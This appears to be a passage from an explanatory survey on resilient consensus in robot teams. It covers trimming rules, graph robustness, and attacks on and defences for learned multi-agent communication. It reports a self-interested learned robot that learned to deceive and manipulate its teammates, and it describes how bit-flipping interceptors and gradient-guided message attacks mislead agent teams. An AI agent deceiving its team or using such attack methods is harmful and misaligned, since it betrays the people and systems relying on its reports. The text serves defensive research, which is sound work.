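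To see why this helps, suppose some honest robots are stuck at the highest value and others at the lowest. If the graph is $(2F+1)$-robust, at least one robot in these groups has at least $2F + 1$ neighbours outside its own group. It discards at most $F$ of their values, leaving at least $F + 1$. At most $F$ of those come from liars, so at least one honest outside value pulls the robot away from its group.

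This argument relies on the limit of $F$ liars around each robot. If the limit applies to the whole team instead, the necessary and sufficient condition is different. It must count how many robots have enough neighbours outside their own group, because if there is only one, the attacker may have captured it. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a 3-robust graph with two groups, where only one robot in each group has three neighbours outside it. An attacker who captures those two robots and holds their values constant prevents agreement when the others trim with $F = 2$.

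They therefore define **$(r, s)$-robustness**. Let $X_S^r$ be the members of $S$ that each have at least $r$ neighbours outside $S$. A graph is $(r, s)$-robust if, for every two non-empty groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no member in common, at least one of these holds:

$$|X_{S_1}^r| = |S_1| \qquad |X_{S_2}^r| = |S_2| \qquad |X_{S_1}^r| + |X_{S_2}^r| \ge s$$

Either every robot in one of the two groups has enough neighbours outside its own group, or at least $s$ robots across both groups do. When $s = 1$, this is ordinary $r$-robustness.

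LeBlanc and colleagues give the following conditions for W-MSR to bring the honest robots to agreement when the graph is fixed. The last row covers Byzantine robots.

| Limit on the liars | What a liar sends | Condition | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ in the whole team | The same value to everyone | $(F+1, F+1)$-robust graph | Necessary and sufficient |
| $F$ among any honest robot's neighbours | The same value to everyone | $(2F+1)$-robust graph | Sufficient; $(F+1)$-robustness is necessary |
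| $F$ in the team or per neighbourhood | Anything to anyone | The graph of honest robots alone is $(F+1)$-robust | Necessary and sufficient |

A $(2F+1)$-robust graph also satisfies the condition in the last row, whichever robots are lying. In a big fleet, the limit per neighbourhood allows many more than $F$ liars in total if they are spread out.

The four robots in the aisle form a (2, 2)-robust graph, so they can tolerate one liar. No graph of $n$ robots is more than $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, even if every robot is linked to every other, so W-MSR cannot guarantee agreement if half the team is lying. For the same reason, $(2F+1)$-robustness requires at least $4F + 1$ robots, which is five for one liar and nine for two.

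Checking whether a graph is $r$-robust is slow because it can mean comparing every pair of groups that share no robots, and twenty robots form about 1.7 billion such pairs. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete for any $r$ of 2 or more, so a method that is fast on every large graph is very unlikely to exist. A team whose links change as it moves can't keep repeating this check.

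### Keeping a flock robust while it moves

In *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues use algebraic connectivity as a substitute for robustness because a computer can calculate it quickly. Algebraic connectivity, written $\lambda_2$, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which records which robots are linked. It is larger when the network is harder to cut into two parts. They show that a graph is at least $\lceil \lambda_2 / 2 \rceil$-robust, so if $\lambda_2 > 4F$, the graph is at least $(2F+1)$-robust and W-MSR is safe to run.

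The robots' controller has three states. When $\lambda_2$ is below its threshold, the robots move only to raise it, in practice by drawing closer together. When $\lambda_2$ is just above the threshold, they head in the direction they are agreeing on but correct their movement so that $\lambda_2$ keeps rising. Once $\lambda_2$ exceeds the threshold by some margin, they move in the agreed direction without this correction.

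They simulated 20 robots with a liar in the middle of the formation, where it had the most influence. The four runs separate the effect of the trimming from that of the graph:

| Liars | Averaging rule | Threshold for $\lambda_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each sending a constant heading | W-MSR, $F = 2$ | 8 | Safe agreement |
| One, sending a heading that swings back and forth | W-MSR, $F = 1$ | 4 | Safe agreement |
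| One | Plain averaging | 4 | The team adopts the liar's heading |
| One | W-MSR, $F = 1$ | Lowered to 2 | The team adopts the liar's heading |

In the last run, the starting formation was 4-robust, which is more than enough to withstand one lying robot. The robots lost that protection as they moved, so a single test of the network before departure would have missed the problem.

The method has a serious gap, which Saulnier and colleagues acknowledge. Every robot has to know $\lambda_2$ and its eigenvector, and both depend on every robot's position. An overhead observer could supply them, but if the robots calculate them from each other's reports, a liar can falsify those reports as well. The simulations also cover only robots that lie in their messages but otherwise follow the controller.

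### Meeting at a point on a floor

A heading or a position along an aisle can be a single number, but a meeting point on a floor has two coordinates, and trimming each one separately is unsafe. Suppose three honest robots stand at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The point (10, 10) is within the honest robots' range on each coordinate but lies far outside the triangle they form. To stay within the area they span, the robots need geometric methods. Saulnier and colleagues describe earlier work on rendezvous that finds safe points by intersecting the areas spanned by different subsets of robots. The computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although a faster approximation exists.

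Lee and Min (2021), in *Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, tested a rendezvous on real robots. Eight small robots with a sensor range of 0.8 metres started at random positions on a 1.6 by 1.0 metre testbed, and the researchers attacked four of them after three seconds. In an example without countermeasures, four compromised robots prevented the meeting. With countermeasures, each robot compared its measurements with a prediction and raised an alarm when the accumulated discrepancy became too large. When measurements were falsified, the alarm came about two seconds after the attack. The robots then used radio signal strength to give the compromised robots less weight, and all eight met.

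Half the team was under attack, which is more than W-MSR can ever tolerate. But the attacker only corrupted measurements or delayed data, and the compromised robots kept running the normal software, including the defence. The test for success was also fairly loose for such a small floor, since it only required every pair of robots to end up within 0.4 metres of each other.

Robots that gather by watching each other instead of exchanging messages face similar limits. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) proves that $n$ robots taking turns to move can meet at one point despite up to $\lfloor \sqrt{n}/2 \rfloor$ Byzantine robots, or 5 in a team of 100. The previous guarantee covered only one Byzantine robot. The robots need no memory, but each must be able to count how many others stand at a given spot and must always complete its move. It is still unknown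 whether such a team can tolerate a fixed fraction of Byzantine robots.

### The cost in radio range

The main objection to W-MSR is that it needs a robust graph, which requires many links. These links use bandwidth and energy, and they restrict where the robots can go. Saldaña, Guerrero-Bonilla and Kumar point out that robots with a fixed radio range can raise their algebraic connectivity only by moving closer together, which is a poor way to search a disaster site.

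The objection is strongest for teams designed to tolerate as many liars as possible. In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) worked out the fewest links a team needs for the highest possible robustness. If the number of robots is odd, more than half of them must all be linked to one another. In a team of 11, seven robots must be within radio range of each other.

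Tolerating only a few liars is much easier for a large team. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a robust graph stays robust when a new robot joins with enough links to any existing members. Five fully linked robots form a 3-robust graph, and each newcomer then needs only three links. A fleet of 1,000 built this way could tolerate one liar in every neighbourhood without any robot needing a long-range radio. The difficulty is keeping those links while the robots drive around.

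LeBlanc and colleagues also proved that W-MSR works if the graph is robust only now and then, as long as the gaps between robust periods never exceed a fixed length. In their simulation, they removed about half the links in nine out of every ten rounds, and the team still agreed but took longer. *Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus* applies this idea by sending robots around closed loops, so that they regularly come within range of different neighbours. This allows a shorter radio range, but the robots must follow set routes.

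Another approach is to build robustness into the movement controller as a constraint. A control barrier function does this by allowing only movements that keep a chosen quantity above a limit. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience using Control Barrier Functions* tested such a controller on real robots that flocked among obstacles with adversarial robots in the team. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a form of robustness as the constrained quantity, so the team can change its formation.

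Many of these controllers, including Saulnier's, need to know the state of the whole team. Lee and Panagou (2025) remove this requirement in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*. They prove that W-MSR succeeds against $F$ liars in total, each sending the same value to everyone, if every honest robot always has at least $F + \lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ neighbours. A robot can count its own neighbours without trusting any other robot.

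In simulations of 11 robots with a radio range of three metres, two robots lied, so each honest robot needed seven neighbours. The robots had orders to move in four different directions. They spread out until the need to keep seven neighbours stopped them, and the honest robots reached agreement every time.

The liars still influenced where the others went. Each robot also reports how well connected it is, and its neighbours take this into account when they move. When the liars understated their connectivity, the others stayed closer to them and the formation shrank. When they overstated it, the team spread out further and one liar dropped below seven neighbours. The proof covers only reports that are off by a constant amount, and it assumes that liars move like everyone else.

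Counting neighbours also scales badly. In a fleet of 1,000, every honest robot would need more than 500 neighbours, whereas a carefully built graph needs only a few links per robot. The robots in the simulation never reached the places they were ordered to go. If a team has to split up to do its job, this controller keeps the robots in agreement but interferes with the job.

Other proposals lower the requirement by adding trusted robots, which the designer assumes an attacker cannot compromise, or by relaying messages over several links, as in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022). *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) proves that when a team's graph is not robust enough for the usual trimming rules to work, a modified rule still gives partial agreement with the leaders.

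*Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (2026) addresses a different attack, in which an attacker disables robots. Its method roughly halves how often the surviving robots lose contact with each other, but tracks targets slightly less well. However, a team that stays connected after losing robots may still be unable to agree if one of the remaining robots lies, as the eight-robot example shows.

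### When the outlier is telling the truth

W-MSR also discards unusual values that are correct. Suppose the robot at 10 in the aisle is honest and follows the rule. The team converges on 3, as it did when that robot was lying, although the mean of the four positions is 4. The result would be the same if it had started at 5 or at 1,000, because the other robots ignore how far beyond 4 it is.

This matters little when the robots are choosing a meeting point, but much more when one robot has noticed something the others can't see. In Mustafa and Modares's example, a leader changes course for a good reason, but its followers may treat the change as an attack and ignore it. Discarding a neighbour's values also removes a link that the team may need.

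Trimming can't avoid discarding true outliers, because it removes values based only on how far they are from the others. To keep them, a robot needs other evidence about who is lying, such as a neighbour's record, the physical properties of that neighbour's radio signal or a direct look at the place in question.

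## What can an attacker do by rewriting messages between learned policies?

W-MSR requires robots to sort the values they receive, so the messages must be numbers on a common scale, such as headings or positions. Robots with learned policies often send other kinds of messages. If developers train the policies and messages together, the robots develop their own code, perhaps a string of 16 bits, and nobody decides what each bit means. A robot can't sort these strings from low to high, and a person reading the traffic can't easily tell a false report from an honest one. An attacker can exploit the code without understanding it if a trained network can find the changes that make the robots act badly.

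### Lying that nobody programmed

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of simulated robots to cooperate in covering an area or finding paths on a grid. Each robot encoded its observation as a list of numbers and sent the list to its neighbours. The researchers then froze the team's policies and replaced one member with a self-interested robot, which kept learning but counted only its own reward. This robot learned to mislead its team, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

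The newcomer's training rule also accounted for the other robots' actions. If a message led a teammate to act in a way that raised the newcomer's reward, the newcomer became more likely to send such messages. It learned to manipulate the others and significantly outperformed them. Blumenkamp and Prorok found that this happens when the robots draw their rewards from a limited pool or compete for resources.

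The newcomer had to practise on the team it was deceiving, and an operator might notice a robot doing that.

### An interceptor on a 16-bit channel

*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that requires no practice. The attacker is a man in the middle who controls no robot and can only flip bits in the 16-bit messages between team members. The attack is black-box, and the attacker doesn't know the team's reward either.

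The attacker needs a recording of each robot's observations, received messages and actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that malware or an insecure network could supply these data. During the attack, the attacker also sees every robot's current observation and message. That is a lot of access for a black-box attacker, and much more than someone listening to the radio channel would have.

The attacker trains entirely offline, in three steps.

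1. **Imitate the robots.** For each robot, a surrogate network learns to predict the recorded action from the observation and messages. Small random changes to the recorded inputs help the surrogate respond to altered messages roughly as the real policy would.
2. **Infer a reward from behaviour.** The attacker assumes that a trained team mostly does what earns it reward, so actions that the team would rarely take are probably bad for it.
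3. **Learn which bits to flip.** An attack network proposes flips, the surrogates predict how the robots would act on the altered messages, and a further network, the critic, estimates how much those actions would benefit the attacker in the long run. The attack network then adjusts its flips to raise the estimate.

In the second step, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid o_j, m_j)$$

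where $N$ is the number of robots and $\hat\pi_j$ is the surrogate for robot $j$. An action to which the surrogate gives a probability of 90% earns the attacker about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% earns about 4.6. This is a rough substitute for the team's real reward, because an unusual action can be harmless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better methods of inferring rewards exist.

In the third step, the attack network gives each bit a value $\delta$, and the altered bit is

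$$m^{\text{adv}} = \delta\,(1 - m) + (1 - \delta)\,m$$

where $m$ is the bit that the robot sent. If $\delta = 0$, the result is $m$, so the bit stays the same. If $\delta = 1$, the result is $1 - m$, so a 0 becomes a 1 and a 1 becomes a 0.

When both inputs are 0 or 1, this formula is the logical operation XOR. A neural network learns by following slopes, and an operation defined only for 0 and 1 has none. The formula also accepts values in between, such as $\delta = 0.3$, so it does have a slope. With respect to $\delta$, the slope is $1 - 2m$, which is +1 for a 0 bit and −1 for a 1 bit. This makes it possible to calculate during training whether moving $\delta$ slightly closer to a flip would do more damage.

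The attacker also receives a penalty for each bit it flips, to keep the altered message close to the original. Wu and colleagues left the penalty out for the first 3,000 training episodes and then raised it steadily, which produced a series of attackers that flipped fewer and fewer bits.

They compared this design with an attack network that writes the altered message directly. To leave a bit unchanged, the flipping network only has to output 0, whereas the direct network has to learn to copy the original. In two of the three tasks, the direct network changed far more bits at the point where each network did the most damage per flipped bit. It changed 38.7% and 65% of them, compared with 7.5% and 28.3% for the flipping network.

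### Three tasks and equal numbers of flips

The robots in all three tasks score by reaching a target, but they depend on messages to different degrees:

- In **predator-capture-prey**, three scouts can see everything, and two capture robots are blind. The capture robots learn where the prey is only from the scouts' messages, 48 bits in all.
- In **partially observable predator-prey**, four predators each see the prey only when it is close, and tell the others where it is.
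- In **speaker-listener**, one robot knows which of three coloured goals is the right one but can't go there. The other knows where all the goals are but has to be told the colour.

Any attack that flips enough bits will do some harm, so over 50 episodes Wu and colleagues compared each attacker with one that flipped the same number of bits at random. The trained attacker did more damage at every number of flips, although the difference was smaller when it could flip only a few bits.

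The most efficient attackers flipped only a few bits. In predator-capture-prey, the attacker flipped 7.5% of the 48 bits, or between three and four. In speaker-listener, it flipped about 8% of the 16 bits, or one to two per message, and could send the listener to the wrong colour. Random flips are much weaker because some bits matter more than others. For example, if the colour depended on only two of the 16 bits, a single random flip would miss both of them seven times out of eight.

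In predator-prey, randomly flipping message bits barely hurt the team, no matter how many were flipped. Wu and colleagues explain that these predators also act on what they see themselves, so irregular changes to the messages don't confuse them much. The blind capture robots and the listener, by contrast, can get the fact they need only from messages.

But the trained attacker made the predators ignore the prey even when it was in view. A policy trained with honest teammates gets little practice in overruling messages that contradict its own sensors. A warehouse robot with a working lidar could make the same mistake, unless its software lets lidar readings override conflicting messages.

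### What a 201% fall in reward means

Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on real robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Small wheeled robots drove on a testbed of 130 by 90 centimetres under an overhead camera. The laboratory prohibits collisions, so the researchers counted a catch when circles drawn around a robot and its target overlapped in the recorded paths. The results are averages over three episodes:

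| Task | Reward, random flips | Reward, trained attacker | Catches, random flips | Catches, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Predator-prey | −0.02 | −0.78 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Speaker-listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The predator-prey row shows the average of the four robots' individual scores. The paper reports an average of −0.71 for the attacked predators, which doesn't match those scores and is the same as the figure from the first task.

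Wu and colleagues report that, compared with random flipping, their attack reduced reward by 465% in simulation and 201% on the robots, averaged over the three tasks. The reductions can exceed 100% because rewards can be negative. In predator-capture-prey, for example, the reward fell from −0.18 by 0.53, which is 294% of 0.18.

Such a percentage depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. If they had added 1 to every reward, the same movements would have produced a fall from 0.82 to 0.29, or 65%. The percentage means almost nothing when the starting reward is close to zero. The paper's printed averages for predator-prey, 0.02 and −0.71, give a fall of 3,650%, which can't be part of an average of 201%. The falls in the other two tasks, 294% and 105%, do average 200%, so the headline figure may leave out predator-prey.

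The percentages also don't measure how far the team fell from its normal performance, because the baseline is a team already under random attack. The difference between 465% and 201% doesn't mean that the attack was more than twice as harmful in simulation. The number of catches is better evidence. It fell to zero or close to it in every task, though three episodes per task is a small test.

The targets had no defence. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. On its own, this would not stop their attacker for long, because a parity check misses any even number of flips and an interceptor who can flip the other bits can also flip the parity bit.

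An attacker who learns to imitate the team needs a lot of recorded data, and the team might detect the recording. Later attacks have reduced what the attacker needs. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who falsifies observations without any record of the robots' actions and who, in several tasks, does at least as much damage as attackers who imitate the team. The attacker in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) still learns by imitation but avoids targeting several team members at once, which makes the attack harder to notice.

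### Which robot, which message and which moment?

An attacker who can alter only a few messages in a team of 20 robots must choose whose to change. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies this choice for a white-box attacker, who can inspect the robots' policies and alters some of the messages that one robot receives.

The method uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input would affect the robot's choice of action. For each message, the attacker adds up the sizes of the gradients for its components. The attacker selects the messages with the highest totals to alter, and targets the robot whose selected messages have the highest combined total. It attacks only when that combined total exceeds a threshold.

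Changing the victim's action may not be enough, because another action can be just as good. A robot that goes around a shelf on the left instead of the right still arrives. Standen and colleagues therefore also tested attacks that push the victim towards the action it rates worst, or that give more weight to actions it rates lower.

The experiments covered five simulated environments, two kinds of communication and three attack frequencies, which makes 30 scenarios. In one environment, up to 20 cars had to cross four junctions without colliding, and each shared its observations with the others. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per episode. When the attacker struck in about half of the time steps and pushed the victim toward the worst-rated action, there were 18 per episode. With an older rule for choosing when to strike, every attack changed the victim's action, but there were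 only 0.16 collisions per episode, presumably because the attacks came when stopping or driving on made no difference.

The new methods improved the attack in half of the 30 scenarios. Choosing messages by gradient worked at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 scenarios, but often no better. When the attacker struck in about three quarters of the time steps at the junctions, an older timing rule caused more collisions (22 against 14).

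The attack had the least effect on teams trained with RIAL, a method for learning to communicate with a small fixed set of messages. No combination of the new techniques had a significant effect on these teams in the large traffic task or in one of the two predator-prey tasks.

Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation task, the reward rose from 1.56 to 1.98 when the attacker struck in a quarter of the time steps. Standen and colleagues explain that the robots had settled on mediocre policies, so forcing them to act differently could improve the result. This also undermines the method's main assumption, that the victim's own ratings of actions are accurate enough for the attacker to find the worst one.

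When the message set is fixed, a robot might stop many of these attacks by replacing any message that isn't in the set with the nearest one that is. In the RIAL teams, valid messages were at least two units apart and the attacker could move each by at most one, so this correction would undo any change of less than one unit. It would not help against bit-flipping on a channel where every 16-bit string is a valid message.

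### Detecting and repairing false messages

A team can also defend itself by judging each message before using it. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, estimated how likely each sender was to be truthful and weighted its messages accordingly. In one of their settings, the honest members of a team of six scored 5.8 each when a naive liar joined them, less than the 7.6 they scored without communicating. The weights raised their score to 11.3, close to the 11.8 of a fully honest team. Against a liar that the researchers call "omniscient", the weights raised the score only from 7.4 to 8.3. Using a median, the method closest to W-MSR's trimming, reduced the score to 8.5 even when nobody was lying.

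Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, went further and tried to repair false messages. In teams using one of three existing communication methods, they trained a randomly chosen member to send messages that minimise the team's reward. The team's score fell by 40% and 33% in two versions of a predator-prey game. Random noise in the messages had caused no obvious drop.

Their filter combines a detector, which estimates the probability that a message is malicious, with a reconstructor, which replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the original. Both parts train on data that records which messages were malicious and what they contained before the attack. In the easier of two traffic tasks, the team's success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4% with the filter.

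The filter failed once the attacker adapted to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker continue training, the predator-prey scores fell again, by about 30% and 20%.

They therefore trained attackers and filters against each other in a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains whatever the team loses. The procedure keeps a collection of each and plays every attacker against every filter. From the results, it calculates a mixture for each side, which is a set of probabilities for using the members of its collection. The mixtures are chosen so that neither side can gain by changing only its own. The procedure then trains a new attacker against the filters' mixture and a new filter against the attackers' mixture, adds both to the collections and repeats. The final defence is also a mixture of filters, so the attacker can't prepare for just one.

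This raised the team's expected score under attack in all six tasks. In the four tasks with positive scores, the score was 2% to 11% higher than with a single filter. These gains are modest for a lot of extra training, and they aren't guaranteed to hold against other attackers, because the filter was trained only against those the procedure found.

The detector also checks each message by its content alone. It can flag an unusual message, but a scout that reports the prey in the north when it is in the south can send exactly the same words or bits as an honest report. To detect the false report, a robot has to compare messages with each other or with its own observations.

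### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, used the comparison between messages to build a defence with a proof. They assume that the attacker can rewrite fewer than half of a robot's incoming messages in any way, and that the robot doesn't know which ones are false.

During training, the policy sees only a random subset of $k$ messages at each step and learns to act on those. In use, the robot runs this policy on every possible subset of size $k$ and gets one suggested action from each. If the actions are separate options, such as "left" or "wait", it takes the one suggested most often. If they are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median.

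A false message affects only the subsets that contain it. Suppose a robot receives $n$ messages, of which $C$ are corrupted. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets of size $k$. A clean subset takes all its members from the $n - C$ honest messages, so there are $\binom{n-C}{k}$ of those. Clean subsets are in the majority if

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

In a team of nine, each robot receives eight messages, which form $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ subsets of two. If two messages are corrupted, $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ subsets contain only honest messages, which is just over half. If three are corrupted, only $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ do, which is less than half. So the robot can tolerate two corrupted messages but not three.

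The size of the subsets makes a big difference:

| Subset size $k$ | Subsets of 8 messages | Clean if 1 is corrupted | Clean if 2 are corrupted | Clean if 3 are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

With single messages, the robot can tolerate any minority of false messages, but its policy has to act on one teammate's report at a time. With subsets of four, it can't tolerate even one false message, because that message appears in 35 of the 70 subsets, exactly half. In a very large team, a random subset contains no false messages with a probability of about $(1 - C/n)^k$. This probability must exceed one half, so pairs tolerate up to about 29% corrupted messages and triples about 21%.

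For continuous actions, a clean majority ensures that the median lies between the lowest and highest values suggested by clean subsets. If the median were above all the clean values, more than half of the suggestions would lie below it, which is impossible for a median. The same reasoning rules out a median below them all. This resembles W-MSR's guarantee that honest robots stay within their original range, and it has a similar weakness, because a value within the range may still be unsafe. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car. If clean subsets suggest driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is also safe. But if some clean subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, a value in between can send the car straight into it.

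When the robot chooses among separate options, it isn't enough for most subsets to be clean, because the clean subsets may disagree. With two corrupted messages out of eight, 13 of the 28 subsets contain at least one of them. If the 15 clean subsets split 12 to 3 between "left" and "wait", and the attacker gets the other 13 to vote for "drive on", then "drive on" wins. The guarantee requires the winning action to have more votes than the attacker can influence, here at least 14, so that at least one clean subset must have voted for it. The robot can check this at every step by counting votes, without knowing which messages are corrupted.

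Sun and colleagues tested the defence in simulation with nine robots that search for food and share what they see, and with ten distributors that manage stock. They set the defence to use subsets of two messages and trained an attacker to minimise one victim's reward. With one or two corrupted messages, the victim did about as well as without an attack. With three, where the guarantee no longer holds, it still did better than undefended robots, some of which did worse than robots that didn't communicate.

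The policy runs once per subset, which means 28 runs per decision in a team of nine and 36 in a team of ten. Larger teams can use a random sample of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

The more serious drawback is that the defence can lose information. The proof shows only that the robot takes an action it might have taken on some pair of clean messages, which is no help if a good decision needs all eight. It also assumes that honest messages contain overlapping information. If only one scout has seen the prey, its message is in seven of the 28 subsets, and the other 21 can outvote it. The defence then ignores an honest message, much as W-MSR ignores an accurate outlier.

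Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, tested a method with voting on Hallway, a task for a small team. Even without an attack, it succeeded only 5.3% and 3.6% of the time in two versions. They attribute this to every message in Hallway being essential.

An alternative is to build each message from long random vectors that are nearly at right angles, so that noise rarely makes one meaning look like another. Under the strongest one-step gradient attack tested, success in the two versions of Hallway fell only from 100% to 92.7% and 90.2%. In a harder battle task, it fell from 67.2% to 18.6%, only slightly better than voting at 15.1%. These attacks add noise to messages, but an attacker who knows the encoding could instead write a well-formed message with a false meaning. Resistance to noise doesn't protect against that.

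### Spreading communication over more channels

Teams with learned policies often rely heavily on a few communication links. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of robots communicated under T2MAC, a method in which robots learn whom to talk to. About 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, which makes those channels obvious targets for an attacker.

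Their defence starts by training an adversary to find those targets. At every time step, the adversary chooses which channels to block, and its reward is higher the further the team's reward falls and the fewer channels it blocks. Without the incentive to block few channels, it could block all of them, which wouldn't show which ones matter. The researchers then retrain the team's communication policy while the adversary keeps blocking the channels it has learned to target, so that the team has to find other ways to share the same information.

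They tested the result in four simulated tasks against an attacker trained to send the most damaging messages. In a battle in the computer game StarCraft II with nine units on the team, the figures were:

| Defence | Wins without attack | Wins under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (T2MAC) | 81.2% | 27.8% |
| Detection and reconstruction | 80.9% | 33.2% |
| Voting over subsets | 82.2% | 37.6% |
| Retraining with blocked channels | 83.7% | 60.4% |

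The ranking under attack was the same in the other three tasks. When there was no attack, the filter slightly reduced performance because, as Ma and colleagues explain, it sometimes "repaired" correct messages.

The low score for voting doesn't contradict its proof. T2MAC's robots choose whom to talk to, so a robot may receive too few messages, or too few that overlap, for honest subsets to outvote false ones.

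Retraining made communication more even. In StarCraft, the frequency of the least-used channel rose from 8.2 to 15.2 and that of the busiest fell from 47.3 to 42.5, while the average hardly changed. In the predator-prey task, the average rose from 23.9 to 26.1, so the team's extra security came with about 9% more communication.

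## What happens when one robot's observations are falsified?

A robot that doubts a teammate's message can check it against its own sensor readings, but not reliably if an attacker has falsified those readings. Nearly all the research on how learned policies cope with falsified readings relies on simulations, in which the attacker makes small changes to the numbers a policy receives as its observation.

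### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model comes from work on single robots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The robot then chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the result still depends on the true state. In their illustration, a car plans its route from a wrong satellite position and hits a wall.

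For each true state $s$, the attacker can only report a state from a set $B(s)$, called the attack budget. In experiments, this set is usually a box, meaning that each number in the observation may change by at most $\epsilon$.

For a fixed policy, it is possible to calculate how much the strongest attacker can do. The policy's value $V(s)$, the reward it can expect from state $s$ onward, satisfies

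$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The false state $\tilde{s}$ appears only inside the policy, while the true state $s$ determines the probability $p$ of each next state $s'$ and the reward $R$. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess for $V$ converges to the true value under attack.

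### Why there may be no best policy

Once there is an attacker, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state, and the robot may have to randomise to do as well as possible. In an ordinary Markov decision process, where the robot knows the true state, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

Suppose robot D in the warehouse aisle receives only a report that the next cell is free or occupied, and the attacker can choose which. D decides once, scoring 1 if it drives into a free cell or waits at an occupied one, and 0 otherwise. If D believes the report, the attacker always lies and D scores 0. If D tosses a coin, it scores a half on average, whatever the report. If D always drives, it scores 1 when the cell is free and 0 when it is occupied. If it always waits, these scores are reversed. D can therefore do well in either state, but no single policy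 is best in both.

A robot with a memory might do better, because it could notice inconsistent reports. But Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that in some cases no policy is best from every starting state, even if it uses everything the robot has observed so far. In the aisle, memory can't help D with its first decision, because D has nothing to remember yet.

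A best policy does exist if you know how likely each starting state is. If the next cell is free nine times out of ten, D should always drive, which scores 0.9 on average. This result depends heavily on the scoring, because a real crash is worse than a needless wait. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that approximates such policies for robots and attackers with memory.

One test used Freeway, an old video game about crossing a busy road, with two possible starting screens so similar that the attacker could pass one off as the other. Without an attacker, the player's value was 0.857. An attacker lowered it to 0.759 when neither side had a memory, but only to 0.817 when both did, because the player could detect some of the manipulation. Memory can also favour the attacker. In a small game built for the study, giving both sides a memory lowered the player's value from 0.25 to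 0.

The Freeway calculation covered only 12 decisions. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30, so this method is too slow to find the best policy for a warehouse fleet.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a policy loses little under attack if its action probabilities hardly change within $B(s)$, but their bound on the loss is loose. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 times the largest single reward multiplied by the change in probabilities, while the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by less than about 1%. It has mainly been used to motivate training methods that keep a policy's output steady.

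### How a small change reverses an action

Suppose D's policy scores "drive" and "wait" as weighted sums of the same three inputs, and D takes the action with the higher score. "Drive" leads by 0.2. The weights for "drive" minus those for "wait" are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3.

The attacker lowers the first and third inputs by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$. These changes reduce the lead by $0.8\epsilon + 0.4\epsilon + 0.3\epsilon = 1.5\epsilon$. The lead reaches zero when $\epsilon = 0.2 / 1.5$, or about 0.133, and D waits if $\epsilon$ is any larger.

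With more inputs, an attacker can reverse the action by changing each one less. If there are 100 inputs and each weight difference is 0.05, the absolute differences add up to 5, and a change of just over 0.04 per input is enough. Random noise has much less effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 100 inputs moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the lead typically changes by about $0.5\epsilon$, a tenth of the $5\epsilon$ an attacker can cause.

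A neural network isn't linear, but over short distances it behaves almost as if it were, and its gradient plays the part of the weights. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, uses this directly:

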